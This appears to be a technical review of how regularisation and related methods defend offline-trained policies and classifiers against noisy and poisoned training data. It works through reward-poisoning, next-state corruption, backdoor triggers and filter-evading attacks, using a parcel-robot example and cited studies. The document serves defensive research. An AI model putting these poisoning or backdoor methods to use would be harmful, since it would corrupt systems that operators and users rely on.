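# Training policies on noisy and poisoned data: regularisation, bootstrapping and ensembles as defences

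## Learned policies and the ways their training data can be wrong

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to an action, such as a camera image to a steering angle or a patient's chart to a dose. Engineers often train policies on recorded data, and errors or deliberate changes in that data can affect how the finished policy behaves. Three families of training methods aim to limit that damage. Regularisation adds penalties to the training objective for complicated solutions or for behaviour that departs from the data. Bootstrap methods train on random resamples of the dataset. Ensembles combine several models, sometimes trained on different parts of the dataset. Much of the theory behind these methods comes from classification, where a model labels separate examples, whereas a policy makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situations that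 follow.

### States, actions and values

A robot delivers parcels in an office building. Its *state* is its location. In the lobby it has two possible *actions*: leave the parcel in a locker, which ends the episode, or go forward into a corridor. The corridor leads to a hall, and the hall leads to the recipient's office, where the robot hands over the parcel. Each step earns a *reward*: 4 for using the locker, −1 for each move, and 10 for handing over the parcel. One recorded step (state, action, reward, next state) is a *transition*, the sequence of steps in one episode is a *trajectory*, and the total reward in an episode is the *return*. The return is 7 if the robot delivers to the office and 4 if it uses the locker.

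A *Q-function* is an estimate of the return that follows from taking a given action in a given state. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial, give the standard recursive form for the best policy:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state (averaged over if it is random), and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards; in the parcel example it is 1. Q can be calculated backwards from the office, where handing over the parcel is worth 10. Going forward is then worth 9 in the hall, 8 in the corridor and 7 in the lobby. Since 7 is greater than 4, a policy that picks the action with the highest Q leads to the office.

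Reinforcement learning normally finds such values by trial and error. *Offline reinforcement learning* learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded interactions, with no new trials. Levine and colleagues give the example of health care, where nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but hospitals hold treatment histories that record the actions physicians chose. The learner therefore cannot check a doubtful record by trying the action again.

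*Behaviour cloning* is simpler. It trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions and ignores rewards. Its known weakness is that mistakes compound, because a single mistake can take the policy into states the data never covered, where nothing limits its error rate. According to Levine and colleagues, if the policy errs at a rate ε on the kind of states in the data, the best possible bound on its mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. The bound grows only as Hε if someone also labels the right actions in the states the policy itself reaches. With ε at 1% and H at 100, and ignoring constants, the first bound allows 100 mistakes and the second allows one.

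### Noise and poisoning

*Corruption* means any wrong data. *Noise* is accidental corruption, such as a faulty sensor reading, and *poisoning* is deliberate. A single bad record may look the same either way. For example, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Diverse Data Corruption*, mention that people annotating a language model's answers may give wrong responses by mistake or on purpose. Noise and poisoning differ in where the bad records fall in the dataset.

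If each recorded reward has an independent error that is zero on average, the error in the mean of n records shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so averaging over enough data recovers the true reward. But an attacker can concentrate errors on chosen records. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who can inspect the dataset and replace any fraction ε of the transitions with arbitrary ones. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 transitions across 10 states with 5 actions each. At least one of the 50 state-action pairs must have 200 records or fewer. Random errors in 1% of the data would affect about two of those records, but an attacker who can replace 1% of the data has 100 replacements to use on them, enough to make at least half of them false. A median or a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values, helps only while false records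 are a minority. A larger dataset doesn't help if the attacker can still replace 1% of it.

Zhang and colleagues use this construction to show that, in the worst case, every learning algorithm loses return of at least order d·H·ε, even if the attacker alters only rewards. The result applies to linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. In a small table of states and actions, d is the number of state-action pairs. Robust supervised learning has no such dependence on dimension, because a classifier or regression model fits one function to all the data. The offline learner has to estimate a separate reward for every pair, and the attacker can target the weakest estimate.

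Outside information can help distinguish clean demonstrations from corrupted ones. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) assumes that someone has already vetted a small set of demonstrations. It trains a discriminator to tell these from the rest of the data, and uses the discriminator's output to give more weight to trajectories that resemble the vetted ones. The method doesn't require knowledge of how the attacker corrupted the data.

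### Which part of a record is wrong

Any of the four fields in a transition can be false. Yang and colleagues corrupted them one at a time in three simulated locomotion tasks, altering 30% of the transitions. For random corruption, they added noise of up to one standard deviation to states, actions or next states, and replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30. For adversarial corruption, they trained an agent on clean data, then searched within the same noise limits for the state, action or next state that the agent assigned the lowest value. They reversed the sign of rewards.

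The table shows their results, averaged over the three tasks, for behaviour cloning and for *implicit Q-learning* (IQL), an offline method that learns values and then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. The figures are *normalised scores*, which rescale return so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Corrupted field | Cloning, random | Cloning, adversarial | IQL, random | IQL, adversarial |
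|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 21.5 | 22.9 | 33.5 | 34.4 |
| Action | 25.7 | 11.6 | 63.3 | 31.0 |
| Reward | 23.8 | 23.8 | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| Next state | 23.8 | 23.8 | 18.6 | 9.3 |

Behaviour cloning uses neither rewards nor next states, so corrupting them changes nothing, though its score is low to begin with. IQL loses half its score when alterations to actions are chosen rather than random, with the same number of records changed and the same limits on each change. Chosen alterations to states did no more harm than random ones. However, *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) reports that even algorithms designed for robustness fail under difficult cases of state corruption and of mixed corruption.

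IQL performs worst when next states are corrupted, and the parcel robot shows why. Suppose the dataset holds ten records of going forward from the hall, all ending at the office. It also holds a few records from a stairwell, where the only recorded move ends the run with a reward of −10. Someone then changes the next state in two of the hall records from the office to the stairwell. The other eight still give the Q-function a target of −1 + 10 = 9, but these two give −1 − 10 = −11, so the average falls from 9 to 5. The corridor's value depends on the hall's, so it falls from 8 to 4, and the lobby's then falls from 7 to 3. The locker is worth 4, so the trained policy leaves every parcel in the lobby, even though every record from the lobby is correct. If only one record had been altered, the lobby's value would have been 5 and the robot would still have gone to the office.

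In value learning, the estimate for one state becomes part of the training target for the state before it, so a false record produces false targets for accurate records. Textbooks call this use of one estimate to update another "bootstrapping", which is unrelated to bootstrap resampling of a dataset. Discounting shrinks the error only slowly, and with γ = 0.99, about two thirds of it remains forty steps back. In classification, by contrast, a wrong label can distort the classifier's output on similar inputs, but it doesn't change the labels of the other training examples.

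Random noise in the next state can also do serious harm. Yang and colleagues found that it gave the Q-function's targets a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Simple averaging works poorly on such targets because a few extreme values can dominate the mean. Random reward corruption had no such marked effect on the targets.

### When the data go wrong, and how to count it

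Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, separate poisoning during data collection from poisoning afterwards. An attacker who interferes during collection, say by blocking the corridor, changes everything the robot does afterwards in that run, so Liu and colleagues count the affected trajectories. An attacker who edits a stored file changes only the edited transitions, so they count those instead. Both differ from a test-time attack, in which the attacker alters what a fixed policy perceives. Stored data are easier to attack, as *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, because the attacker can see the whole dataset at once and doesn't have to alter rewards on the fly.

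The *poisoning size* is the number of items that the attacker adds, removes or alters, and it means little without its unit. In a dataset of 1,000 trajectories with 200 transitions each, one per cent of the transitions is 2,000, which could be ten whole trajectories or two transitions in every trajectory. A defence that tolerates ten bad trajectories would cover the first case but not the second.

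Papers that use the same unit can still count changes differently. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, a framework for certifying offline policies, count additions and removals separately, so replacing one trajectory with another counts as two changes. Liu and colleagues count an alteration as one change. A tolerance of 10 therefore means five replaced trajectories in *COPA* and ten in Liu and colleagues' paper. Other papers limit the attacker to a fraction of the data, as Zhang and colleagues do, or measure how far the values move instead of how many records change.

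### What an attacker may be after

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make the policy worse in general. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this availability poisoning and notes that it usually shows up in a model's standard performance metrics. For a policy, that metric would be its return in tests.

A second aim is to force a chosen behaviour. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) shows that an attacker can make a learner adopt a particular target policy by editing only the recorded rewards, and treats the attack as an optimisation problem of reaching that policy with the smallest total change. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the attacker looks for the reward function closest to the true one, in Euclidean distance, that makes the target policy the only optimal one. A learner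 that correctly optimises these false rewards therefore adopts the target policy.

In the parcel example, an attacker who wants every parcel left in the locker has to close a gap of 3 between the two returns. Adding a little over 3 to the locker's reward would do it. The attacker could instead raise the locker's reward by just over 0.6 and lower each of the four rewards on the way to the office by the same amount. This change is smaller by the Euclidean measure, and no single reward looks out of place.

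The remaining aim is to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that the model learns from the training data but shows only when a chosen trigger is present. NIST traces the idea to a 2017 attack on image classifiers. The attack added a small patch to some training images and changed their label, so the model learned to assign the new label to any image with the patch. A poisoned parcel robot might work perfectly until it passes a certain sticker on the wall, so its average return in tests without the sticker would look normal.

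It is less clear how often poisoning happens outside laboratories. NIST considers it hard to mount because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases it lists are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service, none of which was a policy trained offline. All three kept updating on data that outsiders could supply.

### Three kinds of evidence

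The most common evidence for a defence is the return a policy earns in a clean environment after training on a dataset corrupted in a specified way. Yang and colleagues measured this with four random seeds per setting. Such a result covers only the attack tested, and a different one may do more harm. The state row of the table shows that even an attack designed to be adversarial can be no stronger than noise. Test-time defences for classifiers have already failed against new attacks. NIST cites work that circumvented 13 of them with attacks designed to adapt to each defence.

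A *theoretical bound on lost return* covers every attack that meets its assumptions, but the numbers are often too loose to use. Yang and colleagues prove that corruption costs IQL at most two terms for imperfect imitation plus

2R/(1 − γ)² · √(Mζ/N)

where R is the largest reward, N the number of transitions, ζ the total amount of corruption, and M a measure, never below 1, of how poorly the data cover the relevant behaviour. The formula shows that this part of the loss vanishes if corruption grows more slowly than the dataset. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, however, the factor in front is 20,000, while the discounted return cannot exceed 100. The bound therefore excludes nothing unless ζ/N is below 1 in 40,000.

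A *certificate* is a computed, proved statement that poisoning up to a given size cannot change a result, or cannot lower it beyond a bound. Wu and colleagues define two certificates for policies that vote. One guarantees that the action in a particular state stays the same, and the other gives a lower bound on the return. Liu and colleagues obtain similar guarantees from randomised training, but theirs hold with a stated probability instead of with certainty. A certificate holds for any method of attack, provided the poisoning stays within the given size. However, a certified action can still be a bad one. If the robot had already learned from ordinary noise in the data to use the locker, a certificate could guarantee that an attacker would be unable to change that action.

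## Complexity penalties: when shrinking a model limits the damage

The most common *complexity penalties* add a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers use them mainly against overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its training data and then does worse on new data. Penalties might also keep a model from fitting poisoned records, but researchers disagree about how well this works. The evidence comes from classifiers and regression models, not from policies. It applies most directly to behaviour cloning, which amounts to classification when the policy chooses from a short list of actions.

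### L2 and L1 penalties

A linear model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. With weights w, features xᵢ and targets yᵢ, least-squares training with an *L2 penalty* minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method is called ridge regression, and it has an exact solution:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Each row of X holds the features of one record, y lists the targets, and I is the identity matrix. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary least squares. Neural networks have no such formula, but their training can include the same penalty.

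An *L1 penalty* uses the absolute value |wⱼ| in place of wⱼ². An L2 penalty pulls less on a weight as it gets close to zero, but an L1 penalty keeps pulling with the same strength, so it sets many weights to exactly zero. Linear regression with an L1 penalty, known as LASSO, therefore also selects features. The *elastic net* combines both penalties.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a model predicts a reward from two sensor readings. The ten clean records all have features (1, 0) and target 1. An attacker adds one record with features (0, 0.1) and target 5. The clean records determine the first weight but contain no information about the second, so training without a penalty sets the second weight to 5/0.1 = 50 to fit the false record. If the second sensor then reads 1, the prediction will be 50 too high.

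With λ = 1, the second weight is about 0.5, while the first falls only from 1 to 0.91. In this example, ridge regression multiplies each unpenalised weight by s/(s + λ), where s is the sum of that sensor's squared readings. The first sensor has s = 10, which gives a factor of 10/11, and the second has s = 0.01, which gives about 1/100. An L1 penalty of the same strength would set the second weight to exactly 0 and the first to 0.95.

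This protection depends on the false reading being small. If the attacker can enter a reading of 10 and a target of 500, which also imply a weight of 50, then s is 100 and the penalised weight is 49.5. Limiting the values a record may contain can therefore matter as much as the penalty.

In the second example the false record contradicts the clean ones. There is one feature, and ten clean records have x = 1 and y = 1, so the correct slope is 1. The attacker adds a record with x = 10 and y = −10. The fitted slope is

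−90/(110 + λ)

Without a penalty, the fitted slope is −0.82, even though ten of the eleven records fit a slope of 1. Setting λ to 110 halves it to −0.41, and setting λ to 1,000 brings it to −0.08. The penalty only pulls the slope towards zero, so no value of λ makes it positive. A classifier that used the sign of the prediction would therefore label all ten clean records wrongly at every value of λ.

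A complexity penalty protects the fit in directions that the clean data leave undetermined, but it can't correct for a false record that has more influence on the fit than all the clean records combined.

### How far one record can move the weights

The general argument for penalties is that they make a learning algorithm *stable*, meaning that changing one training record barely changes the result. An L2 penalty guarantees this under certain conditions.

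Take a convex loss averaged over n records, and add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. (Papers differ on whether to sum or average the loss, so the same λ can mean different strengths.) Suppose that no single record's loss has a gradient longer than G. At the fitted weights, the gradient of the whole objective is zero. If an attacker replaces one record, the gradient at that point becomes at most 2G/n. The penalty ensures that the gradient grows by at least λ for each unit of distance from the minimum, so the new minimum lies within 2G/(λn) of the old one. If the attacker replaces k records, the limit is

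2Gk/(λn)

The result requires G to be finite. Squared error has no largest gradient, because an attacker can make the error on a false record as large as they like. This is how a single record could reverse the slope in the second example. For the logistic loss, a standard loss for classifiers, G is the length of the longest feature vector. Training can also keep G finite by clipping gradients, a separate family of defences. The limit in the result also depends on the attacker's share of the data, k/n, and not on the size of the dataset.

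The guarantee also concerns weights, whereas an attacker usually cares about decisions. By similar reasoning, the weight vector can't be longer than G/λ. Doubling λ therefore halves both how far the attacker can move the weights and how long the weight vector can be. A linear classifier that uses only the sign of its output gives the same labels if all its weights are halved, so a smaller shift in smaller weights can change just as many labels. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) reaches a related conclusion for training that combines gradients by a robust rule rather than a plain average. A penalty can rule out manipulation towards weight vectors longer than 1/λ, but its effect vanishes for much shorter vectors.

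An L1 penalty provides less stability than an L2 penalty. If two sensors give almost identical readings, the L1 penalty is the same whether the first sensor has weight 1 and the second 0, or the reverse, and a single record can switch the fit from one to the other. An L2 penalty is lowest when the two weights are equal, so it favours splitting the weight between them.

### Attacks on models with a fixed penalty

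In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2015), Xiao, Biggio and colleagues attacked LASSO, ridge regression and elastic net models that detect malware in PDF files using features that describe each file's logical structure. The attacker adds a small number of files to the training set and chooses their features to maximise the trained model's loss on clean data. In the strongest version, the attacker knows the training data, the features and the learning algorithm. In a weaker version, the attacker designs the files on a substitute dataset, then adds them to the real training set.

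Poisoning less than 5% of the training samples made LASSO's choice of features almost random. The L2 penalty did slightly better than the other two, but all three classifiers were very vulnerable. These results suggest that penalties offer little protection against an attacker who plans around them. However, Xiao and colleagues used the same value of λ regardless of how much of the data was poisoned.

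### Relearning the penalty under attack

Three papers by one group argue that the fixed λ made penalties look worse than they are. The first is by Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*. They point out that a defender who tunes λ would choose a different value once the data contained poison, and they include this choice in the attack. The problem has two levels. At the inner level, training fits the weights to the poisoned data:

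w* = the w that minimises L(D ∪ P, λ, w)

Here L is the loss, D is the clean training data and P is the poison. At the outer level, the defender chooses λ to reduce the loss on a separate validation set V, while the attacker chooses P to increase it:

min over λ, max over P, of L(V, w*)

The validation set V has to be trustworthy. Ordinary cross-validation repeatedly holds out part of the training data, so the held-out parts would contain poison too, and λ would be tuned partly to fit it. The attacker in this threat model knows everything, including the contents of V, but can't alter V.

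The problem is intractable to solve exactly, so the researchers approximate it. They start with copies of real training points and reverse their labels. They then train the model for a limited number of steps and calculate how small changes in the poisoned features and in λ would affect the validation loss. They adjust the features to raise the loss and λ to lower it, then repeat the cycle. This procedure may stop at a local solution, so a stronger attack could exist.

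The 2020 experiments used three two-class image tasks: telling handwritten 0s from 8s, T-shirts from pullovers, and dogs from fish. Each had 512 training images and 171 trusted validation images, and the attacker controlled up to 85 training points, or 16.6%. When a neural network classified the dog and fish images with λ fixed at a tiny value, its error rose to 12% at the highest level of poisoning. With λ relearned, the error rose moderately and levelled off once 10% of the data was poisoned. A large fixed λ kept the error steady under attack but made it higher than necessary when there was no attack.

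In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) tuned λ by cross-validation on clean data and kept it fixed during the attack, much as Xiao and colleagues had done. The attacks were very effective against this setting, as they were against a tiny λ. Relearning λ instead of fixing it reduced the damage considerably, and performance without an attack was as good as with the λ tuned on clean data.

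The largest set of experiments is by Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*. They used 5,000 training images per task, poisoned up to 35% of them, and averaged results over ten random splits. The three tasks again had two classes each: telling 0s from 8s, trousers from pullovers, and aeroplanes from frogs. The trusted set had 500 images for the first two tasks and 1,000 for the third. The learned λ rose with the share of poison and then levelled off. The benefit was greater for neural networks than for logistic regression, probably because a more flexible model gives the attacker more ways to change its decisions. L1 and L2 penalties reduced the error about equally well, even though L1 lacks the stability guarantee, which suggests that choosing λ on trusted data accounted for much of the protection.

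The 2023 paper also measures changes in feature selection, using an index that is 1 when two sets of selected features are identical and about 0 when they overlap no more than expected by chance. Poisoning lowered the index in every case, and penalties slowed the fall. The relearned λ generally preserved less of the original selection than a large fixed λ, because it was tuned for low error rather than consistent features. Relearning λ is therefore a better defence against classification error than against changes in which features a model relies on.

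When the researchers varied the size of the trusted set and relearned λ, smaller sets gave lower error on the digits and clothing, while larger sets gave lower error on the aeroplanes and frogs. Their attacker can also use the trusted set, and poisoned points that work well on a larger set are more likely to work on new images.

The need for trusted data is still the main practical limit. The 2020 experiments used one trusted image for every three training images. A defender with that much vetted data could instead use it to reweight the training records, as in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that more specialised methods could use the trusted data differently, and claim only that standard tuning of a standard penalty already helps.

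### When a stronger penalty increases the error

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, took a less favourable view of penalties. Their defender filters out suspicious training points, then trains a linear classifier with an L2 penalty. The attacker adds poisoned points designed to pass the filter, equal in number to 3% of the clean data. These attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam-detection dataset and from 12% to 29% on a dataset of film reviews.

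Of the paper's three attacks, the *influence* attack moves poisoned points step by step in the direction that most increases test error. The other two start from "decoy" weights, which perform badly on test data but still fit the training data fairly well. The *KKT* attack, named after a set of mathematical conditions for an optimum, solves for poisoned points that would make training produce those weights. The *min-max* attack repeatedly adds the point that the current model fits worst, among those the decoy weights fit well. Koh and colleagues also prove that, for a two-class model of this kind, an attacker can put all the poison in just two places without weakening the attack. Clustering the poison this way helps it get past a filter that removes points far from their neighbours.

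Koh and colleagues designed the attacks for λ = 0.09 on the Enron data, then varied the defender's penalty λ from 0.009 to 0.9. With one filter, which discarded points far from the centre of their class, the test error generally rose as the penalty grew stronger. This filter doesn't depend on the trained model, so it removed the same points each time, and the change in error came entirely from the penalty. At λ = 0.009, the influence attack produced an error below 10%, but the min-max attack still produced 22%.

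Koh and colleagues infer that their attacks don't exploit overfitting, because a stronger penalty would have weakened attacks that did. They suggest that a heavily penalised model is less able to fit both the poisoned and the clean points, so it makes more mistakes on clean data. Part of this increase in error may be the usual effect of a strong penalty, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also saw without any attack. Even so, the penalty didn't reduce the total error.

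The outcome was different with a filter that discards points the model fits poorly. This filter depends on the trained weights, and a stronger penalty sometimes helped it catch points it would otherwise have missed. A penalty can therefore be useful as part of a filter even where it does harm by itself.

### Why the findings differ

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that their results and those of Koh and colleagues are not directly comparable because the attackers face different constraints. The most important difference is probably where the attacker can place poisoned points. In the experiments with relearned penalties, the attacker could place them anywhere within the valid range of pixel values and did not have to evade a filter. Without a penalty, these points made the weights grow, which an L2 penalty directly opposes. Some of the tasks also gave the attacker a lot of freedom. The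 dog and fish images had 2,048 features but only 512 training records, so the data left at least 1,536 independent directions undetermined, as it did the second sensor in the first worked example.

In Koh and colleagues' attacks, the poisoned data had to pass a filter. In two of them, the attacker aimed for weights that already fitted the clean data fairly well, and the poisoned points formed a few tight clusters. A cluster of identical points affects training in the same way as one heavily weighted point, so these attacks are closer to the second worked example, where the penalty shrinks the fit without correcting it.

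Trusted data can't fully explain the disagreement. If Koh and colleagues' defender had used a trusted set to choose λ from the range tested, it would probably have chosen a weak penalty, because error generally rose with the penalty's strength. But the min-max attack still caused an error of 22% at the weakest setting, so in that case tuning λ could have avoided additional harm from the penalty without providing much protection.

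The two groups also made different assumptions about what the attacker knows. The group that relearned the penalty designed new attacks for each value of λ it compared, while Koh and colleagues reused attacks built for a single λ. The influence attack may have done poorly at λ = 0.009 because it was designed for a penalty ten times as strong. Koh and colleagues' suggestion that defenders might prefer weaker penalties is therefore less well supported than their finding that stronger ones failed to help.

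### Later findings

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, give a mathematical reason why a penalty can shrink a backdoor's planted response without disabling it. They studied ridge regression on random data from two classes, labelled −1 and +1. The attacker adds a trigger pattern to a fraction θ of the records, all from class −1, and changes their labels to +1. The backdoor works if the model gives a positive output for a new record with the trigger. With no poison, this happens half the time by chance.

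For large datasets, Granziol and Flynn derive the mean and spread of the model's output on such records. The success rate depends on the ratio of the mean to the spread. Their formulas can be applied to a case where 1% of the records are poisoned, the trigger has strength 3, and there are 0.013 features per record, their figure for a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Raising λ from 0 to 1 then cuts the mean output from 0.165 to 0.086. But the spread also falls, from 0.118 to 0.059, and the success rate rises slightly, from 92% to 93%. With no penalty, reducing the poisoned share to 0.1% would lower the success rate to 56%.

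Granziol and Flynn conclude that how closely the model aligns with the trigger depends far more on the poisoned share than on the penalty. In realistic settings, they find that a larger λ tends to make the backdoor more successful, and they report consistent results for a neural network trained on small colour photographs. But the relationship isn't uniform across all settings.

Gradient regularisation, which penalises the size of the loss's gradient instead of the size of the weights, has shown more promise against backdoors. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) tested it on two image datasets and found that stronger regularisation reduced the success of a backdoor that used a small L-shaped patch. When training also included altered copies of the images, the attacker needed to poison a much larger share of the data. But every increase in the penalty lowered the model's performance on the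 test set, so the defender loses accuracy even if no attack takes place.

The effect of a penalty can also depend on when the poisoned data arrives. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) examined classifiers that learn a series of tasks, one of which contains poisoned data. The regularisation here limits how much the model changes from one task to the next. Making it stronger reduced the harm to later tasks but increased the harm to earlier ones. A model that couldn't change at all would be immune to new poison but unable to learn from new clean data.

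## Penalties in policy learning: staying close to the data and distrusting gaps in it

A complexity penalty acts on the weights of any model. Policy learning also has penalties that act on behaviour, meaning how often the policy takes each action. An *entropy penalty* discourages a policy from being too certain of one action. A *divergence penalty* discourages it from choosing actions in different proportions from a reference policy, which in offline learning is usually the recorded behaviour. *Pessimism* lowers the estimated value of actions on which the data contain little information. The results below concern policies, not classifiers, although some of the policies were trained by trial and error instead of from a fixed dataset.

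### Entropy and divergence

The usual measure of how far a policy π departs from a reference policy π₀ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a single state it is

KL(π, π₀) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

It is zero when the two policies match. If the reference gives every action the same probability, the divergence equals a constant minus the entropy of π, so an entropy penalty is a special case. With a penalty of strength 1/β, the learner looks for the policy that maximises

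Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − (1/β) KL(π, π₀)

and the solution is

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(β(Q(a) − V))

where V is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β means a strong penalty.

In the lobby, the parcel robot can use the locker for a return of 4 or go to the office for a return of 7. With β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses each option equally often, the penalised policy uses the locker 4.7% of the time and earns 6.86 on average instead of 7. Suppose an attacker raises the locker's recorded reward to 7.1. A policy with no penalty would always use the locker and earn 4, while the penalised policy uses it 52% of the time and earns 5.4 on average. But if the attacker raises the recorded reward to 10, the penalised policy uses the locker 95% of the time and earns only 4.1.

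### Why the penalty amounts to a game against false rewards

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that maximising a penalised return is the same as maximising the return against an adversary who changes the rewards. The argument takes only a few steps for a single state and the KL penalty.

Let the adversary lower the reward for action a by Δ(a), where a negative Δ raises it. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that the adversary may choose any changes that satisfy

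Σₐ π₀(a) exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1

Write q(a) for π₀(a) exp(βΔ(a)), so that the q values add up to at most 1. Then Δ(a) = (1/β) log(q(a)/π₀(a)), and the average amount the policy loses is

Σₐ π(a)Δ(a) = (1/β) [KL(π, π₀) − Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/q(a))]

The last sum is never negative, and it is zero when q equals π. The most the adversary can take away is therefore (1/β) KL(π, π₀), which is the penalty. The policy with the best penalised return also has the best return under the worst permitted changes.

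For whole episodes, Husain and colleagues describe a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair. The ordinary return is linear in these frequencies, and subtracting a convex penalty makes it concave. Any concave function is the minimum of a family of linear ones, and here each linear function corresponds to a different reward function plus a term that penalises the adversary for choosing it. A minimax theorem then allows the maximum over policies and the minimum over rewards to be swapped, so the penalised policy is optimal for the worst-case rewards.

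In the parcel example, the worst permitted changes lower the office return by 0.64 and raise the locker return by 2.36. Both returns are then 6.36, so the robot has no reason to prefer either option. The policy earns at least 6.36 on average, whatever permitted changes the adversary makes.

### Changes outside the guarantee

The set of permitted changes is narrow. With two actions, an even reference and β = 1, the adversary can't lower either reward by more than 0.69, and can't lower one without raising the other. If an attacker inflates only the locker's recorded reward, the true rewards fall outside this set for every value of β, because they differ from the recorded ones by a decrease with no matching increase. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover such an attack, although the penalty did reduce the damage from one in the example above.

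The set also depends on how the penalty is written. An entropy penalty and a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy produce the same policy, but they differ by a constant that changes the set. In the entropy version, the adversary can only raise rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that this led earlier researchers to suggest a stronger penalty might make a policy less robust. In the KL version, a stronger penalty enlarges the set, as expected.

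States and transition probabilities are fixed in this argument. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves the equivalence in the other direction, from uncertain rewards to a penalty, but again with known transitions. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, protection against changed transitions requires a further penalty on the value function. A false next state can act like a very large change in reward, as the two altered hall records did in the earlier example.

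Husain and colleagues also ran two small simulations with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns by trial and error with an entropy penalty. In one task, swinging a pendulum upright, they added about 5 to every reward of −5 or less, which made bad positions look better. In the other, a running task, they added about 3 to every reward of zero or less. They measured performance on the true rewards. Some entropy gave better results than none, but too much made them worse. These changes only raised rewards, so, like the inflated locker reward, they fall outside the guarantee. The benefit may come from the general caution of a policy that doesn't commit fully to one action.

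### Implicit Q-learning as a penalised problem

IQL has no explicit divergence penalty, but its final step solves a divergence-penalised problem. It trains three functions on the recorded transitions. The Q-function minimises the average of

(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²

and the state value V minimises the average of

w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

where w is τ if Q is larger than V and 1 − τ otherwise. With τ above one half, V moves towards the values of the better recorded actions. For example, if the lobby records contain equal numbers of locker and forward actions, worth 4 and 7, then τ = 0.9 gives V = 6.7. The method never has to estimate the value of an action that nobody recorded. Finally, the policy maximises the average of

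exp(βA(s, a)) · log π(a|s), where A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A is the *advantage*, or how much better an action is than the state's value. Researchers call this step *weighted imitation*.

IQL's hidden penalty uses the behaviour in the dataset, π_D, as its reference. The best penalised policy in each state is proportional to π_D(a|s) exp(βA(s, a)). A network can be trained to match this ideal policy by minimising the KL divergence from it to the network's policy, which means maximising the average of log π(a|s) over actions drawn from the ideal policy. The dataset already contains actions in the proportions π_D, so weighting each record by exp(βA) is sufficient. IQL's imitation step does this, apart from a factor for each state that doesn't change the answer if the network is flexible enough. With the advantages of 0.3 and −2.7 from the example and β = 1, IQL uses the locker 4.7% of the time,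 the same as the entropy-penalised policy, because the two actions were equally common in the data.

Yang and colleagues, who compared IQL with several other offline algorithms, removed parts of it in turn and found that the imitation step contributed more to its robustness than the uneven weighting in the loss for V. Their bound on how much return IQL loses to corruption also concerns this step. Its corruption term, given earlier, grows with the square root of ζ/N, the total corruption divided by the number of transitions, so halving it takes a fourfold reduction in corruption. The two terms for imperfect imitation add up to

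√(2M) · R/(1 − γ)² · (√ε₁ + √ε₂)

where R is again the largest reward, and ε₁ and ε₂ measure how imperfectly the policies trained on clean and on corrupted data imitate their targets.

The bound requires coverage, meaning that no state-action pair may be more than M times as common under the ideal policy as in the data. This must hold for the clean data and for the corrupted data with its own ideal policy. The proof also assumes that IQL has found the correct optimal values, which is a strong simplification because a false next state can easily spoil the values of earlier states. The square root therefore describes how well imitation withstands corruption once the values are right, and is less informative about value learning.

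### When the recorded actions are false

A policy that stays close to the data also stays close to any poison in it. Yang and colleagues themselves acknowledge that holding a policy to a corrupted dataset can lower its performance or turn it away from its original goal.

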